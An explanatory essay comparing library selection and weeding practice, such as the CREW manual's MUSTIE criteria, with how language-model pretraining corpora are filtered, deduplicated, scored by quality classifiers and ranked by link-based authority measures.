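# Library Collection Development Principles and the Curation of AI Training Corpora

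## How do libraries choose and discard books, and how is a training corpus built?

Collection development is the work of deciding what a library holds. Librarians use written criteria to select new material, review existing holdings and remove what is no longer worth keeping. The criteria cover the authority of a work's author or publisher, how current and accurate the work is, and whether anyone still needs it.

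Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, must also choose which texts to collect. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, a model learns to predict text by training on a large corpus. Current corpora contain trillions of tokens, each a word or part of a word. Most of the text comes from the web, and automatic filters select the pages. Some researchers have proposed that developers borrow practices from libraries and archives. How much they can borrow depends on how libraries and archives select material and how developers build corpora.

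### Collection policies and selection

A collection policy is a library's written statement of what it collects, which criteria it uses, and how it reviews and removes material. The American Library Association's *Selection Criteria*, a set of model lists last updated in 2018, recommends that every library have such a policy, that its governing board approve it, and that all staff know it. *CREW* (Larson, 2012), a manual mainly for small and medium-sized public libraries, says the policy should also cover gifts and disposal. It warns against simply adopting another library's policy, because each library has its own users.

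The association's sample list for public libraries has seventeen criteria for content. The first is authority, meaning the standing of an author or publisher as a source on the subject. Others include currency (whether the work is up to date for its subject), objectivity, clarity, depth of treatment and the representation of diverse points of view. Accuracy is not on the public list by name, perhaps because public libraries buy so much fiction. It is on the academic list, and the school list includes "accurate and authentic factual content from authoritative sources".

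Under the public list, an item "need not meet all of these criteria", so a library can select a pamphlet with no authority for its "importance as a document of the times". The association adds that choosing a book does not amount to endorsing it. Librarians need to know the rest of the collection to apply some of the criteria, such as whether the library represents diverse points of view and how a book relates to what the library already has on the subject.

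Librarians buy books without reading all of them first. Larson says they usually select books by reading reviews, going through catalogues and considering what patrons ask for. The American Library Association lists attention from critics as a separate criterion and recommends review outlets for each type of library, such as *Booklist* for public libraries and *Choice* for academic ones. Larson also suggests checking whether a book is self-published or came from an "instant" press that may have skimped on editing, and treats a book that no standard source ever reviewed as a candidate for removal. School Library Journal's *To Weed or Not to Weed?* includes similar questions about the writer's qualifications and whether the book has a bibliography.

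Much of a library's apparent judgement of accuracy therefore comes from the editor and reviewer who have already looked at the book. All of this is professional advice, and busy selectors may well do less than it recommends.

### Weeding and the CREW formula

Weeding is the routine review of a library's holdings to find items to remove. The standard American guide has been CREW (Continuous Review, Evaluation, and Weeding), a manual that the Texas State Library first issued in 1976 and Larson later revised. Larson recommends that librarians review the whole collection at least once every five years, and cites a professional rule of thumb that about 5% of it should be removed each year.

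For each subject the manual supplies a formula in three parts, for example 8/3/MUSTIE. The 8 is the number of years since the book's latest copyright date. The 3 is the number of years since anyone last borrowed or used it. MUSTIE is a checklist of faults. A librarian should consider the book for discard if it is over either limit or has any one of the faults. An X in place of a number means that the factor does not count for that subject. The six letters stand for:

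- Misleading: factually inaccurate, often because knowledge has moved on since publication.
- Ugly: worn, stained or smelly beyond sensible repair.
- Superseded: a new edition or a much better book on the subject exists.
- Trivial: of no discernible literary or scientific merit, usually the leftovers of a fad.
- Irrelevant: of no use to the community that this particular library serves.
- Elsewhere: easy to get through interlibrary loan or in electronic form.

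The numbers depend on how quickly books on a subject go out of date. Computer books get 3/X, so they come up for review after three years however often people borrow them. Medicine gets 5/3, with the advice to weed "ruthlessly" because old medical information can be dangerous. History gets 10/3. Folklore gets X/3, since folktales do not go out of date.

In a hypothetical case from 2012, a library owns an illustrated introduction to the planets, copyright 2004, that was last borrowed four months ago. The formula for astronomy is 5/3/MUSTIE, so the book is past the five-year age limit but well within the three-year limit on time without use. It also lists nine planets. Astronomers reclassified Pluto in 2006, and Larson specifically tells librarians to weed titles that include it as a planet, so the book fails on M (misleading) as well. Recent borrowing can sometimes save an old book, but Larson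 says librarians should still remove books with erroneous information and buy a newer title on the same subject. Michael Faraday's *Chemical History of a Candle*, which is far older, stays on the science shelves for its historical value.

Librarians use the formula only to identify candidates for discarding. Larson estimates that libraries can discard probably 80% of the items that nobody has borrowed in three years, but insists that a librarian look at each one. A book may get heavy use inside the building, or it may be listed under the wrong subject heading, where nobody can find it.

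The Texas State Library and Archives Commission archived the manual in 2025 and has no plans to update it. In *A Gold Standard Tool for Library Weeding Was Quietly Shut Down*, Jensen (2025) checked saved copies of the commission's website and found that a notice replaced the full text between December 2024 and late February. The South Dakota State Library's *Public Librarian's Guide to Weeding* still recommends the manual's basic approach.

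By then the manual had also become evidence in a lawsuit. In *Little v. Llano County*, a case over seventeen books that Texas county officials had ordered off the shelves, the plaintiffs contrasted those removals with ordinary weeding, which they described as neutral maintenance. In May 2025 the Fifth Circuit federal appeals court ruled against them. The majority quoted the manual's advice to discard material with biased or outdated views and called it "unmistakably viewpoint discrimination". Jensen objects, correctly, that the manual is an aid to decisions and compels nobody to do anything, but this does not fully answer the court. Anyone who copies the librarians' criteria copies neutral ones, such as copyright date and loan record, along with one that requires judging viewpoints: "biased, racist, or sexist terminology or views", which Larson lists under poor content.

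### From web crawl to training corpus

Corpus builders have no equivalent manual, but they have converged on much the same procedure. *FLUX* (2026), a paper on filtering web text, describes the core design of existing pipelines as "largely homogeneous", so one well-documented example shows much of how the others work. The Allen Institute for AI, a research non-profit, built a corpus named Dolma 3 for its Olmo 3 models, and *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives the whole recipe. Researchers still train on the same mix, as in *SwaFlow* (November 2026).

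The raw material for a training corpus is a web crawl. Common Crawl, a non-profit, sends software across the web several times a year and puts the pages it collects in a public archive. *June 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (Common Crawl, 2026) reports 2.10 billion pages from 40.8 million hosts. Only 479 million of the addresses were new, so Common Crawl had already visited more than three quarters of them. The August 2026 crawl has 2.14 billion pages. Ettinger and colleagues started with 252.6 billion documents from 104 of these crawls, up to the end of 2024.

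The next step is text extraction. The archive stores each page as code, and a program has to separate the main text from the menus, advertisements and cookie notices around it. Common Crawl also offers ready-made plain text, but *MoganBert-TR* (2026), which describes a Turkish language model, avoided it because menus and boilerplate remain in it. Extraction can also lose useful information. According to *CORTEX* (2026), Resiliparse, the extraction program that Ettinger and colleagues used, does not reliably recover structured metadata such as the date of publication. This metadata is the closest thing a web page has to a book's copyright page, and it can be lost before anyone has assessed the page.

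The builders then filter the documents by simple rules. For Dolma 3, they removed documents from addresses on a blocklist of spam and pornography, then those that were too short, too long, too repetitive or too full of symbols. They used a small language-identification program to keep only English documents. These steps cut the collection from 252.6 billion documents to 38.8 billion.

Rules this crude can discard text they weren't meant to catch. *CuraWeb* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which describes a comparable corpus built at the Chinese company Meituan, examines a common rule that discards pages with too low a share of alphabetic characters. The rule is meant to remove garbled text, but it also removes mathematics, because formulas are mostly symbols. With the traditional set of rules, the team would have kept 12.7 billion of 39.1 billion documents. After dropping five rules, loosening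 three and exempting mathematics, science and code from this stage, it kept 34.2 billion, over 21 billion more.

Removing duplicates eliminated most of the documents still in the Dolma 3 pool. Exact copies made up 67% of the pool, and deleting them left 12.8 billion documents. To find near-copies, the builders used MinHash, a technique that reduces each document to a short list of numbers computed from its overlapping runs of words, so that documents with mostly the same text get mostly the same numbers. They kept the document with the latest crawl date from each cluster of near-copies, which left 9.8 billion. This rule loosely resembles the librarian's S for superseded, although a crawl date is weak evidence of when a page was written. Finally, the builders deleted long passages that recurred across documents, such as standard headers and footers, which left 9.7 billion documents.

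Li and colleagues found that word-matching still missed many pages made from the same template with different figures, such as salary calculators for every American state. Some templates accounted for hundreds of thousands of documents. They then searched for pages with similar meaning, which reduced their corpus from 7.97 billion to 6.42 billion documents.

Developers then assign each remaining page a topic and a quality score. Ettinger and colleagues sorted their pages into 24 topics and used a quality classifier to divide each topic into 20 tiers, which produced 480 bins. A quality classifier is a small model that scores each document so that developers can decide whether to keep it.

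Mixing is the step that most resembles a purchasing budget. The builders had about 9.3 trillion tokens from web pages, academic PDFs, computer code and other special sources, and wanted about 6 trillion. To choose the proportions, they trained many tiny models, each on a different blend, and tested them on a set of tasks. From the results they estimated which blend would score best, and for web text that blend leaned heavily towards science and software. Within each topic they also repeated the best-scoring pages. In one example, they dropped the lowest-scoring 40% and used the top 5% seven times.

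| Source in Dolma 3 | Tokens available | Tokens in the mix | Share of the mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages from Common Crawl | 8.14 trillion | 4.51 trillion | 76.1% |
| Academic PDFs | 972 billion | 805 billion | 13.6% |
| Computer code | 137 billion | 409 billion | 6.89% |
| Mathematical web pages | 34.1 billion | 152 billion | 2.56% |
| Scientific papers with LaTeX notation | 21.4 billion | 50.8 billion | 0.86% |
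| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 3.69 billion | 2.51 billion | 0.04% |

An encyclopedia is among the first things a library buys, but the last row shows that Wikipedia makes up only one part in 2,500 of this blend. That is largely because Wikipedia is tiny compared with the web. Ettinger and colleagues also argued that small sources, even valuable ones, may have little effect during pretraining and belong in a shorter stage that follows it. A library starts from the needs of the people it serves, whereas the team chose the blend that did best on a selected set of tests. When the team gave more weight to tests of mathematics or coding, the procedure produced a different blend.

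The last step is training, in which the model predicts each next token in the corpus and adjusts its internal numbers, called parameters, after every batch. The larger Olmo 3 model, with 32 billion parameters, trained on 5.5 trillion tokens.

Dolma 3 is not especially large by current standards. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) was trained on 20.7 trillion tokens, and Oepen, Arefyev and colleagues (2026) offer an open collection of 30 trillion tokens in almost 200 languages. Not every developer starts from the crawl. *OPEN-1B* (2026) combines four earlier releases, relies on their creators' quality filters, and adds only three light filters of its own. This saves a great deal of work, but it is close to what Larson tells librarians not to do, because each inherited filter reflects someone else's idea of what a corpus is for.

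### Where the two practices part

The most obvious difference is scale. Dolma 3 had 9.7 billion documents left after duplicates were removed. A person who spent ten seconds on each, without sleeping, would need about three thousand years. Scoring therefore has to be automated, and the models that do it are small. Li and colleagues had GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, label 500,000 documents, then trained a far smaller model to label billions more in the same way.

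Scoring at that scale also changes how selection decisions are made. A librarian may take a book that fails several criteria because it is strong on another. Li and colleagues set minimum scores for writing, coherence, completeness and safety, and dropped any document that fell below one of them, which removed 11 billion documents. The main reason for rejection was poor format, such as garbled text and broken sentences, and factual correctness had little influence.

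If the nine-planet book were a web page, it would pass the rules in the Dolma 3 recipe because it is in English, of reasonable length and cleanly written. If several sites had copied it, the builders would keep the copy with the latest crawl date. The page would be classed under science, a topic the mixing step gives extra weight to, and with a high enough quality score it might be included in the corpus seven times. No step in the recipe checks the number of planets. A librarian using the CREW manual would quickly catch the error, but only because the manual mentions Pluto.

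The librarian also has the title page, which gives the author, publisher and year. Most of the advice on authority and currency starts from those facts. Corpus builders have a little of this information, since they know each page's web address and use it for their blocklists. But models are usually trained on the text alone, so a paragraph from a medical journal and one from a supplement seller differ only in their wording.

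Once a library weeds a book, nobody can borrow it there again. Larson noted that e-books had already complicated this, because deciding to discard one is separate from removing it, and a library may need its vendor's help to do so. Carrying out the decision is much harder with a language model. Developers can delete a page from the corpus in moments, but training has already adjusted a finished model's parameters to that page and billions of others. The sure way to undo this is to pretrain again without the page. For the larger Olmo 3 model, pretraining and the short stages that follow it took about 47 days, most of them on 1,024 processors.

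## What do today's quality classifiers measure?

A quality classifier is a small model that learns from a first batch of judgements and extends them to billions of other pages, so the meaning of its score depends on those judgements and on how accurately the model copies them. Three filters from 2024 set the pattern that much open research still follows, and their builders published enough detail to check the judgements and the accuracy of the copying.

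### How developers built the main filters

The FineWeb-Edu filter comes closest to using a reader's opinion. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) describes how a team started from FineWeb, a corpus of 15 trillion tokens from 96 Common Crawl archives. The team had Llama 3 70B, a large language model from Meta, rate 460,000 pages for educational value on a scale from 0 to 5. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) reprint the prompt, which uses an additive point system, in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*. A page earns the first point if it has some basic information on an educational topic, even among advertisements. It earns the third if it is coherent and introduces ideas that belong in a school curriculum, and the fifth if it is perfectly suited to teaching at primary or grade school. The team aimed the scale at school level to avoid favouring highly technical pages, such as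 the abstracts of scientific papers. The prompt has no criteria for a page's accuracy, author or date.

Running Llama on all 15 trillion tokens would cost far too much, so the team trained a small model to predict its ratings. An embedding model with about 110 million parameters turns each page into a list of numbers, with similar texts getting similar numbers. A linear regression then computes a weighted sum of these numbers, using weights that bring the sum as close as possible to Llama's rating. The team fitted the weights on 410,000 of the rated pages and tested the small model on the other 50,000. Its F1 score, which reflects both wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected pages, was 82%. This measures agreement with Llama, whose ratings the team treated as correct. The embedding model takes in at most 512 tokens, so a long page's score probably depends on only its first few hundred words.

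The team rounded each score to a whole number and dropped every page below 3, which left 1.3 trillion tokens, under 9% of FineWeb. It then compared models with 1.71 billion parameters trained on 350 billion tokens from either the filtered or the unfiltered corpus. Filtering raised accuracy from 33% to 37% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school, university and professional subjects where guessing would give 25%. On ARC, a set of grade-school science questions, accuracy rose from 46% to 57%. These gains are unsurprising, since the filter selects school material and the tests include school questions. The team also used test results to choose the threshold of 3, which it judged the best compromise between knowledge tests like these and others such as HellaSwag, a test of common sense.

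The DCLM filter estimates how likely a web page is to belong to a set of good examples rather than a random sample of the web. *DataComp-LM* (2024) built it with fastText, a simple, fast program that classifies text by the words in it, and trained it on about 400,000 documents, half from each group. The good examples came from OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of instructions with model answers, and from high-scoring posts on ExplainLikeImFive, a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms. *DataComp-LM* kept the 10% of pages that the filter scored highest.

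This filter raised the average score of one-billion-parameter models on a core set of tests from 27.5 to 30.2. Several alternatives did less well. Keeping the pages with the highest PageRank, a measure based on links from other pages, lowered the score to 26.1.

The team also tried classifiers trained on more conventional examples of good text. With larger models, a classifier trained to recognise Wikipedia led to a score of 35.7, and one trained on a mixture of Wikipedia, books and other web pages led to 37.5, compared with 41.0 for the instructions and Reddit posts. Adding Wikipedia, books, scientific papers and similar sources to the filtered corpus lowered the average from 31.1 to 29.9, although the same addition improved three less strictly filtered corpora. These results make a Reddit forum a better model of quality than an encyclopedia, which a librarian would find odd. The team was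 looking for whatever raised its scores, and answers to questions resemble the tests more than encyclopedia entries do.

Both filters discard around nine tenths of the text, which is a problem for anyone who wants to train on 15 trillion tokens. *Nemotron-CC* (Su, Kong and colleagues, 2024) adds that about 80% of what remains in each corpus is near-duplicates. The Nvidia team combined three classifiers. Two follow FineWeb-Edu's method but use ratings from other large models, and the third is DCLM's own. Each classifier ranks all pages into 20 groups of about equal size, numbered from 0 (worst) to 19 (best), and a page's final score is the highest of its three. A page that two classifiers place in the bottom group still gets the top score if the other ranks it in the best 5%.

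The team then sorted the 20 groups of scored pages into five quality levels by testing how each group affected a model's performance. It took a partly trained model with 8 billion parameters, continued the training with extra pages from one group at a time, and compared the results on nine tasks. A page labelled "high" in Nemotron-CC therefore comes from a group that raised test scores.

In a comparison on 13 crawls, the combined classifier rated 25% of the text as high quality, against 8% for FineWeb-Edu's classifier and 11% for DCLM's. Models trained on the three selections scored almost the same, so the combined classifier's advantage is mostly that it selects more text. In the paper's headline result, a model scored 5.6 points higher on MMLU than one trained on DCLM, but its training corpus also contained about half a trillion tokens of synthetic data. The gains below come from each team's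 own comparison, with different models and tests, so they do not show which filter is best.

| Filter | What the score is based on | Text selected | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | Llama 3's ratings of value for school teaching | Under 9% of tokens | MMLU from 33% to 37% and ARC from 46% to 57%, compared with FineWeb |
| DCLM | Resemblance to instruction data and popular Reddit explanations | Top 10% of documents | Core average from 27.5 to 30.2, compared with filtering by rules only |
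| Nemotron-CC | The highest rank from three classifiers | 25% of text rated high quality | Average of 59.4, compared with 59.0 for FineWeb-Edu's classifier and 58.4 for DCLM's |

These filters are still in use. In *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (September 2026) wrote that filtering with models had become the dominant method, and they treat DCLM's filter as the standard one. *EngGPT2* (2026) describes a language model from March 2026 whose training data included FineWeb-Edu pages selected with the original threshold of 3.

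Newer work tends to change the examples or add steps. *MiniCPM4* (2025) describes a filter that also uses fastText, because it takes little compute, but its good examples are more varied and include textbook-style text written by models. In *AI can Autonomously Evolve Pretraining Data Curation* (2026), Mi, Shan and colleagues started from academic pages in Nemotron-CC, sorted them by subject, and had a language model clean up each page instead of dropping it. Their model averaged 44.1 across 18 tests, against 42.4 for one trained on DCLM's corpus and 36.5 for one trained on FineWeb-Edu.

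All of this comes from open research, and the leading companies may well use something different. *ESSENTIAL-WEB V1.0* (2025), a paper from the company Essential AI, notes that developers rarely disclose what is in their training data, even when they release the model.

### What the scores track

"Quality" has no fixed meaning in this literature. In *Assessing the Role of Data Quality in Training Bilingual Language Models*, Seto, ter Hoeve and colleagues (2025) found three senses in earlier papers, none of them accuracy: fluent language, long-form text, and informative, textbook-like text.

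The two best-known quality classifiers, FineWeb-Edu's and DCLM's, mostly select different pages, which suggests that they measure different properties. Su and colleagues ran both on one crawl and found 11.4 million distinct pages that at least one of them rated as high quality. Both classifiers chose 10.1% of these pages, FineWeb-Edu's alone chose 35.4%, and DCLM's alone chose 54.4%. Two unrelated filters that selected the same shares of text as these classifiers usually do would overlap by roughly 5%, so the classifiers agree only about twice as often as chance would predict.

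Human judgments do not settle which classifier is right. In an appendix to *DataComp-LM*, 16 AI students and professors judged about 500 random pages as good or bad for training a language model, three to a page. Their instructions gave a prayer line's telephone schedule as an example of a bad page and a recipe for noodles with mushrooms as an example of a good one. The team then checked how well various filters matched these judgments. The filter that matched best asks a language model whether a page would be helpful. Given one page that people had accepted and one they had rejected, it ranked the accepted page higher about 82% of the time. Yet models trained on the pages it selected scored only about 28.5 on the core tests. Several fastText filters led to scores above 31, although the best and the worst fastText filters both matched people's judgments only about 73% of the time.

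This was a small exercise. The annotators were volunteers from AI research with no training in selection, and they agreed with each other 71% of the time on average. Their instructions encouraged them to look at the tests the models would face. Even so, the result casts some doubt on whether expert selectors would improve a corpus, because the pages people consider good may not be the ones that raise test scores. The team suspects that human selectors would produce a corpus with too little variety.

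#### Rewriting pages without changing the facts

In a study reported in May 2026, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz tested whether presentation affects the score. They had a language model rewrite 100,000 random pages from FineWeb in the style of Wikipedia, instructing it to keep all the facts, add no new ones, and stay within 10% of the original length. They then scored both versions with FineWeb-Edu's classifier and the two Nvidia trained for Nemotron-CC.

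| Classifier | Mean score, original | Mean score, rewritten | Share of pages lifted over the threshold of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.19 | 1.49 | 6% |
| Nemotron-CC, ratings from Mixtral | 1.17 | 1.60 | Over 7% |
| Nemotron-CC, ratings from Nemotron | 1.18 | 1.59 | 5% |

The paper's figures for the last column are slightly inconsistent. The abstract gives about 7% for FineWeb-Edu, while the results section gives 6% for FineWeb-Edu and 7% for the Mixtral version. Either figure is large for a filter that normally keeps less than a tenth of the text.

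One of the pages was a chatty review of a cup of tea with chocolate chips in it. The rewritten version has the heading "Preparation and Experience of a Notable Cup of Tea", refers to the reviewer as "a user", and adds no information about tea. Its score rose from 0.52 to 2.76, which passes because the FineWeb-Edu team rounds scores to whole numbers. A lesson plan on binary code that was already tidy barely changed, going from 4.17 to 4.15. When the researchers repeated the exercise on 20,000 pages from each of 26 subject areas, the average score rose in every area.

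Part of the problem comes from the large model that supplied the original ratings. The researchers asked master's students to rate 100 pages by FineWeb-Edu's criteria, with three students rating each page, and the students' ratings averaged 0.77 points below those of Llama 3.1 70B. The researchers had picked the pages from those where rewriting changed the score most, so the gap on ordinary pages may be smaller.

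Style is arguably part of what the filter should measure, since its prompt gives points for coherence and clear writing, and a rewritten page may be easier to learn from. When Su and colleagues rewrote low-quality pages in the style of Wikipedia before training on them, the average test score rose from 52.5 to 54.0. A rewritten page's higher quality score may therefore reflect its value for training. But the increase isn't evidence of reliability, because the rewriting prompt allowed no change to the facts, and a language model can tidy up a false page as easily as a true one. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz warn that someone with an agenda could use such rewriting to get material past the filters.

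#### Why resemblance is a poor guide to quality

Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, examined why such filters work at all. The first version of their paper had the title *The Data-Quality Illusion*. It deals with filters like DCLM's, which learn to tell a small reference set of good documents from ordinary web text. A perfectly trained classifier of this kind gives a page *x* the score

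s(x) = p_ref(x) / (p_ref(x) + p_web(x))

where p_ref(x) is the probability of finding *x* in the reference set and p_web(x) is the probability of finding it on the web. Only the ratio between the two matters. Suppose that recipes make up 5% of the reference set and 5% of the web, while physics problems make up 1% of the reference set but only 0.1% of the web. A typical recipe then scores 0.5 and a typical physics problem 0.91, even though recipes are five times as common among the examples of good text. A page gets a high score for being unlike the rest of the web as much as for being like the reference set.

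The researchers, most of them at Apple, trained models of 350 million parameters on filtered versions of RedPajama-V2, a web collection of 32 trillion tokens. They filtered it with several reference sets in turn, making the filter stricter step by step. Accuracy on the easier ARC questions generally rose as the filter became stricter. If the selected pages resembled the reference set, the models should also have become steadily better at predicting the reference text. With every set except the ARC questions, their predictions improved up to a point and then got worse. For two sets, models trained on strictly filtered data predicted the reference text worse than a model trained on the unfiltered collection did.

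In a further experiment, the researchers built a reference set large enough to train on directly. A model trained on it answered 50.1% of the questions correctly. They then built a new filter with the same set as its standard, and a model trained on the filter's top 1% of web pages answered 53.8% correctly. Some of the reference set was mediocre, and the filter in effect ignored the parts that looked like ordinary web text. The researchers conclude that these filters help mainly by removing bad pages, and they advise against using them to select a tiny "golden" subset.

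They also asked whether the score is strictly a scale of quality. By their definition, one corpus is cleaner than another if a model trained on the clean corpus predicts the dirty one better than a model trained on the dirty corpus itself. This can happen because noisy text is hard to learn from. When they made text dirtier by shuffling the tokens in some documents, training on cleaner mixtures mostly improved prediction of the dirtier ones. They found no such order when they graded real pages by classifier score, which suggested to them that the score reflects similarity of style or subject.

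Their definition is so demanding that even an accurate reference book might fail it, since training on an encyclopedia doesn't necessarily help a model predict spam. The models were also small, and most of the results rest on a single test. But the explanation fits the rewriting study well, and it would account for the low overlap between FineWeb-Edu and DCLM, whose builders started from different examples.

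### From one score to many labels

If quality scores largely follow subject and style, developers could label those directly and choose the balance themselves. *Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) presents a system for this called WebOrganizer, which sorts web pages into 24 topics, such as health or science and technology, and 24 formats, such as tutorials or academic writing. The researchers used large language models to label a sample, then trained small models with 140 million parameters to reproduce the labels. They then used hundreds of tiny trial models, as the Dolma 3 team did later, to find the blend of topics and formats that would give the best results on MMLU and HellaSwag.

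Models trained on the original blend averaged 51.6 across nine tests. Applying FineWeb-Edu's quality filter to that blend raised the average to 54.2, while switching to the new blend without a filter raised it to 54.6. Using the new blend and the filter together raised it to 56.2.

Wettig and colleagues also measured how much of a filter's benefit comes from the mix of topics and formats it produces. FineWeb-Edu's filter raises the share of pages about education and history and lowers the share about business, entertainment and travel. When the researchers reproduced its proportions of topics and formats without using its scores for individual pages, they kept up to 84% of the gain. Most of the filter's benefit therefore seems to come from selecting subjects and genres, and relatively little from separating good pages from bad ones on the same subject. Reproducing the proportions from DCLM's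 filter worked considerably less well than using the filter itself, so its scores must reflect something else about the pages.

However, it has its own subject bias. Ma and colleagues found that it keeps too little text related to computer code, and that models trained on its selection did worse on code than models trained on a sample chosen for variety.

The best blend also depended on the test, so there is no single best corpus here, just as there is no single best library. The best blend for MMLU had more science, history and health, while the best for HellaSwag had more pages on hobbies and fashion and many more tutorials. Combining the blend with a quality filter in effect gives each subject its own threshold, much as the CREW manual sets different age limits for different subjects.

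*ESSENTIAL-WEB V1.0* goes much further in the direction of a library catalogue. It describes a collection of 23.6 billion web documents, or 24 trillion tokens, in which every document has labels in twelve categories. Three of these give the subject, using the Free Decimal Correspondence, a public-domain counterpart of the Dewey Decimal System that many libraries use to arrange their shelves. A page on algebra gets 5 for science, 51 for mathematics and 512 for algebra. Other labels cover:

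- the type of document, in a broad and a fine version, the latter taken from WebOrganizer
- the depth of reasoning, the education a reader needs, and technical correctness
- the kind of knowledge and the mental effort involved, from a scheme that teachers use to set learning goals
- damage to the text, such as leftover menus or missing passages.

The labels come from a language model, Qwen2.5-32B, which annotated 104.6 million documents. The team used a sample of the annotated documents to train a model with half a billion parameters that works 50 times faster. They then ran the smaller model on the whole collection, which took 512 processors about a week.

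To find out how clear the labels are, the team compared Qwen's choices with those of two stronger models, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.5, on 2,017 random documents. It used a variant of Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that allows for luck:

κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

Here P_o is the share of documents on which two annotators agree, and P_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If two annotators agree on 76% of documents and would agree on 50% by chance, kappa is 0.52.

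Kappa was 0.88 for the broadest subject label and 0.64 for the finest. It was 0.88 for the education a reader needs and 0.67 for depth of reasoning. Technical correctness had the lowest value of the twelve categories, 0.52. These figures somewhat overstate agreement, because an annotator could give two labels in a category and the team counted a single match as agreement. All three annotators were also language models, so they could make the same mistake and give a page with a widespread error the same wrong label. The small model that labelled the full collection came within 3% of Qwen's agreement.

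The subject labels work well for finding documents on a topic. In the annotated sample, the single code for mathematics picked up 98.0% of pages from a manually checked list of mathematics sites, while selecting only 0.5% of all documents. A basic fastText classifier had to keep nearly half of the collection to find as many of those pages.

The benefit for training is less consistent. The team took a partly trained model with 2.3 billion parameters and finished its training on different selections of data. When trained on mathematics data selected by labels, the model scored 21.3% on a test of school word problems, compared with 4.8% for DCLM's corpus and 26.4% for FineMath, a corpus built specifically for mathematics.

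For medicine, the team selected scientific pages that showed reasoning and had a good label for technical correctness. The resulting model scored 29.5% on the medical questions in MMLU, slightly below the 31.0% for a model trained on DCLM's corpus. Applying DCLM's filter to the same pages raised the score to 39.2%. As with WebOrganizer, combining labels with a quality score worked better than using either alone. The team used the correctness label only in combination with others, so the result does not show whether that label helped.

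Correctness is the only one of the twelve labels that bears on reliability, which makes it the most interesting to a librarian. A web page that lists nine planets would probably score well with FineWeb-Edu's classifier, because the prompt favours clear introductions for beginners. DCLM's filter might also score the page highly if it reads like an answer to a child's question. The correctness label could count against the page, but only if the labelling model detects the error, and the models agree least on this label.

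### Library criteria and the text of a page

Some of what librarians look for, most notably clarity, is in the text itself, and classifiers can estimate it reasonably well. Other criteria depend on facts outside the text, such as who wrote it, what else the collection holds, or what has happened since publication. Training a better classifier on the same text would not supply those facts.

| Library criterion | What the text of a page can show | What the text alone cannot show |
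|---|---|---|
| Authority | Credentials and references that the page itself gives | Whether they are genuine, and what standing the author or publisher has |
| Currency | Dates and events that the page mentions | When an undated page appeared, and whether knowledge has moved on since |
| Reliability | Contradictions, and errors that the labelling model recognises | Errors that the model shares, and claims that need checking against other sources |
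| Objectivity | Loaded wording and one-sided argument | Facts the author left out, and who paid for the page |
| Clarity | Most of it, including structure and fluency | Whether the intended readers actually understand it |
| Depth of treatment | Length, steps of reasoning and the education a reader needs | Whether the page omits something important about its subject |
| Diverse points of view | The position that one page takes | Whether the rest of the corpus already represents that position |
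| Superseded | A notice that a newer version exists | A newer edition or a better page elsewhere |
| Trivial | Subject, genre and tone | Later value as a document of its time |
| Use and relevance | The readers that the page addresses | Whether anyone reads it or needs it |

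## Can the authority of a source be computed?

Authority comes first on the American Library Association's list of criteria. To compute it, developers would need information from outside the page and would need to know what they were measuring.

The best-known account comes from Patrick Wilson, a philosopher who became dean of the library school at Berkeley. In *Second-hand knowledge* (1983), Wilson argued that people learn little of what they know from their own experience and take the rest from others, whom they do not trust equally. Someone has cognitive authority for a person if they influence that person's thinking and the person would consciously accept the influence as proper.

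Authority in this sense depends on the source, the subject and the person who trusts the source. A cardiologist's patients may trust her on heart disease but not on tax law, and a patient who distrusts hospitals may not trust her at all. A measure of authority would therefore need all three inputs, but almost every signal available for the web gives one number per site. Some library scholars disagree with Wilson and treat authority as a property of the work itself, but a single number for a site would still have to cover both heart disease and tax law.

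A library serves a particular community, so its librarians know roughly who will be trusting a source. The developers of a general-purpose model have to decide whom they are judging a source for, because the model has users of every kind.

### Links and votes

Search engines have long treated a link as a kind of vote, and Common Crawl publishes a link-based rank for web hosts and domains. It uses harmonic centrality, which measures how close a site is to all the others. The score of a site *v* is

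H(v) = Σ 1/d(u, v)

where the sum runs over every other site *u*, and d(u, v) is the smallest number of links a reader must follow to get from *u* to *v*. A site one link away adds 1, a site two links away adds 1/2, and a site with no route to *v* adds nothing.

This example uses a hypothetical web of five sites. The last column shows what happens if the newspaper publishes an exposé of the supplement seller that links to the seller's site.

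| Site | Links to | Score | Score after the exposé |
|---|---|---|---|
| Font library | Nothing | 4 | 4 |
| Medical journal | Font library | 1.83 | 1.83 |
| Newspaper | Medical journal, font library | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Health blog | Newspaper, font library | 1 | 1.5 |
| Supplement seller | Health blog, font library | 0 | 1.5 |

The journal's score of 1.83 is the sum of 1 for the newspaper, 1/2 for the blog and 1/3 for the seller. The font library comes first because every other site loads its typeface from there. Real rankings can have the same problem, since the graphs described in Common Crawl's *cc webgraph statistics* include links to fonts, images and scripts. The exposé raises the seller from the bottom to the same level as the newspaper, because the formula counts a hostile link the same as any other.

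PageRank, the older measure, gives each site a share of the score of every site that links to it. Spammers can inflate it by building thousands of pages that link to one another, and Common Crawl considers harmonic centrality harder to manipulate. Neither measure takes subject into account. When the DCLM team kept the pages with the highest PageRank, its models got worse.

Link rank nevertheless influences most corpora before any filter runs. Burns (2026), in *How SEOs Are Using Common Crawl's Web Graph Data*, explains that Common Crawl's software visits sites with high harmonic centrality more often, so more of their pages reach the archive. The highest-ranked domains include Facebook, Google, YouTube and Wikipedia. Millions of people publish on Facebook and YouTube, so a librarian would not rate either platform as a single source.

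Marketers have noticed the connection too. One consultant built a free tool that shows the rank of about 18 million domains. Burns, who works for Common Crawl, suggests that a single link from a well-connected site could raise a domain's score more than dozens from isolated ones. As more people work to raise their rank, it will become a less reliable measure of a site's authority.

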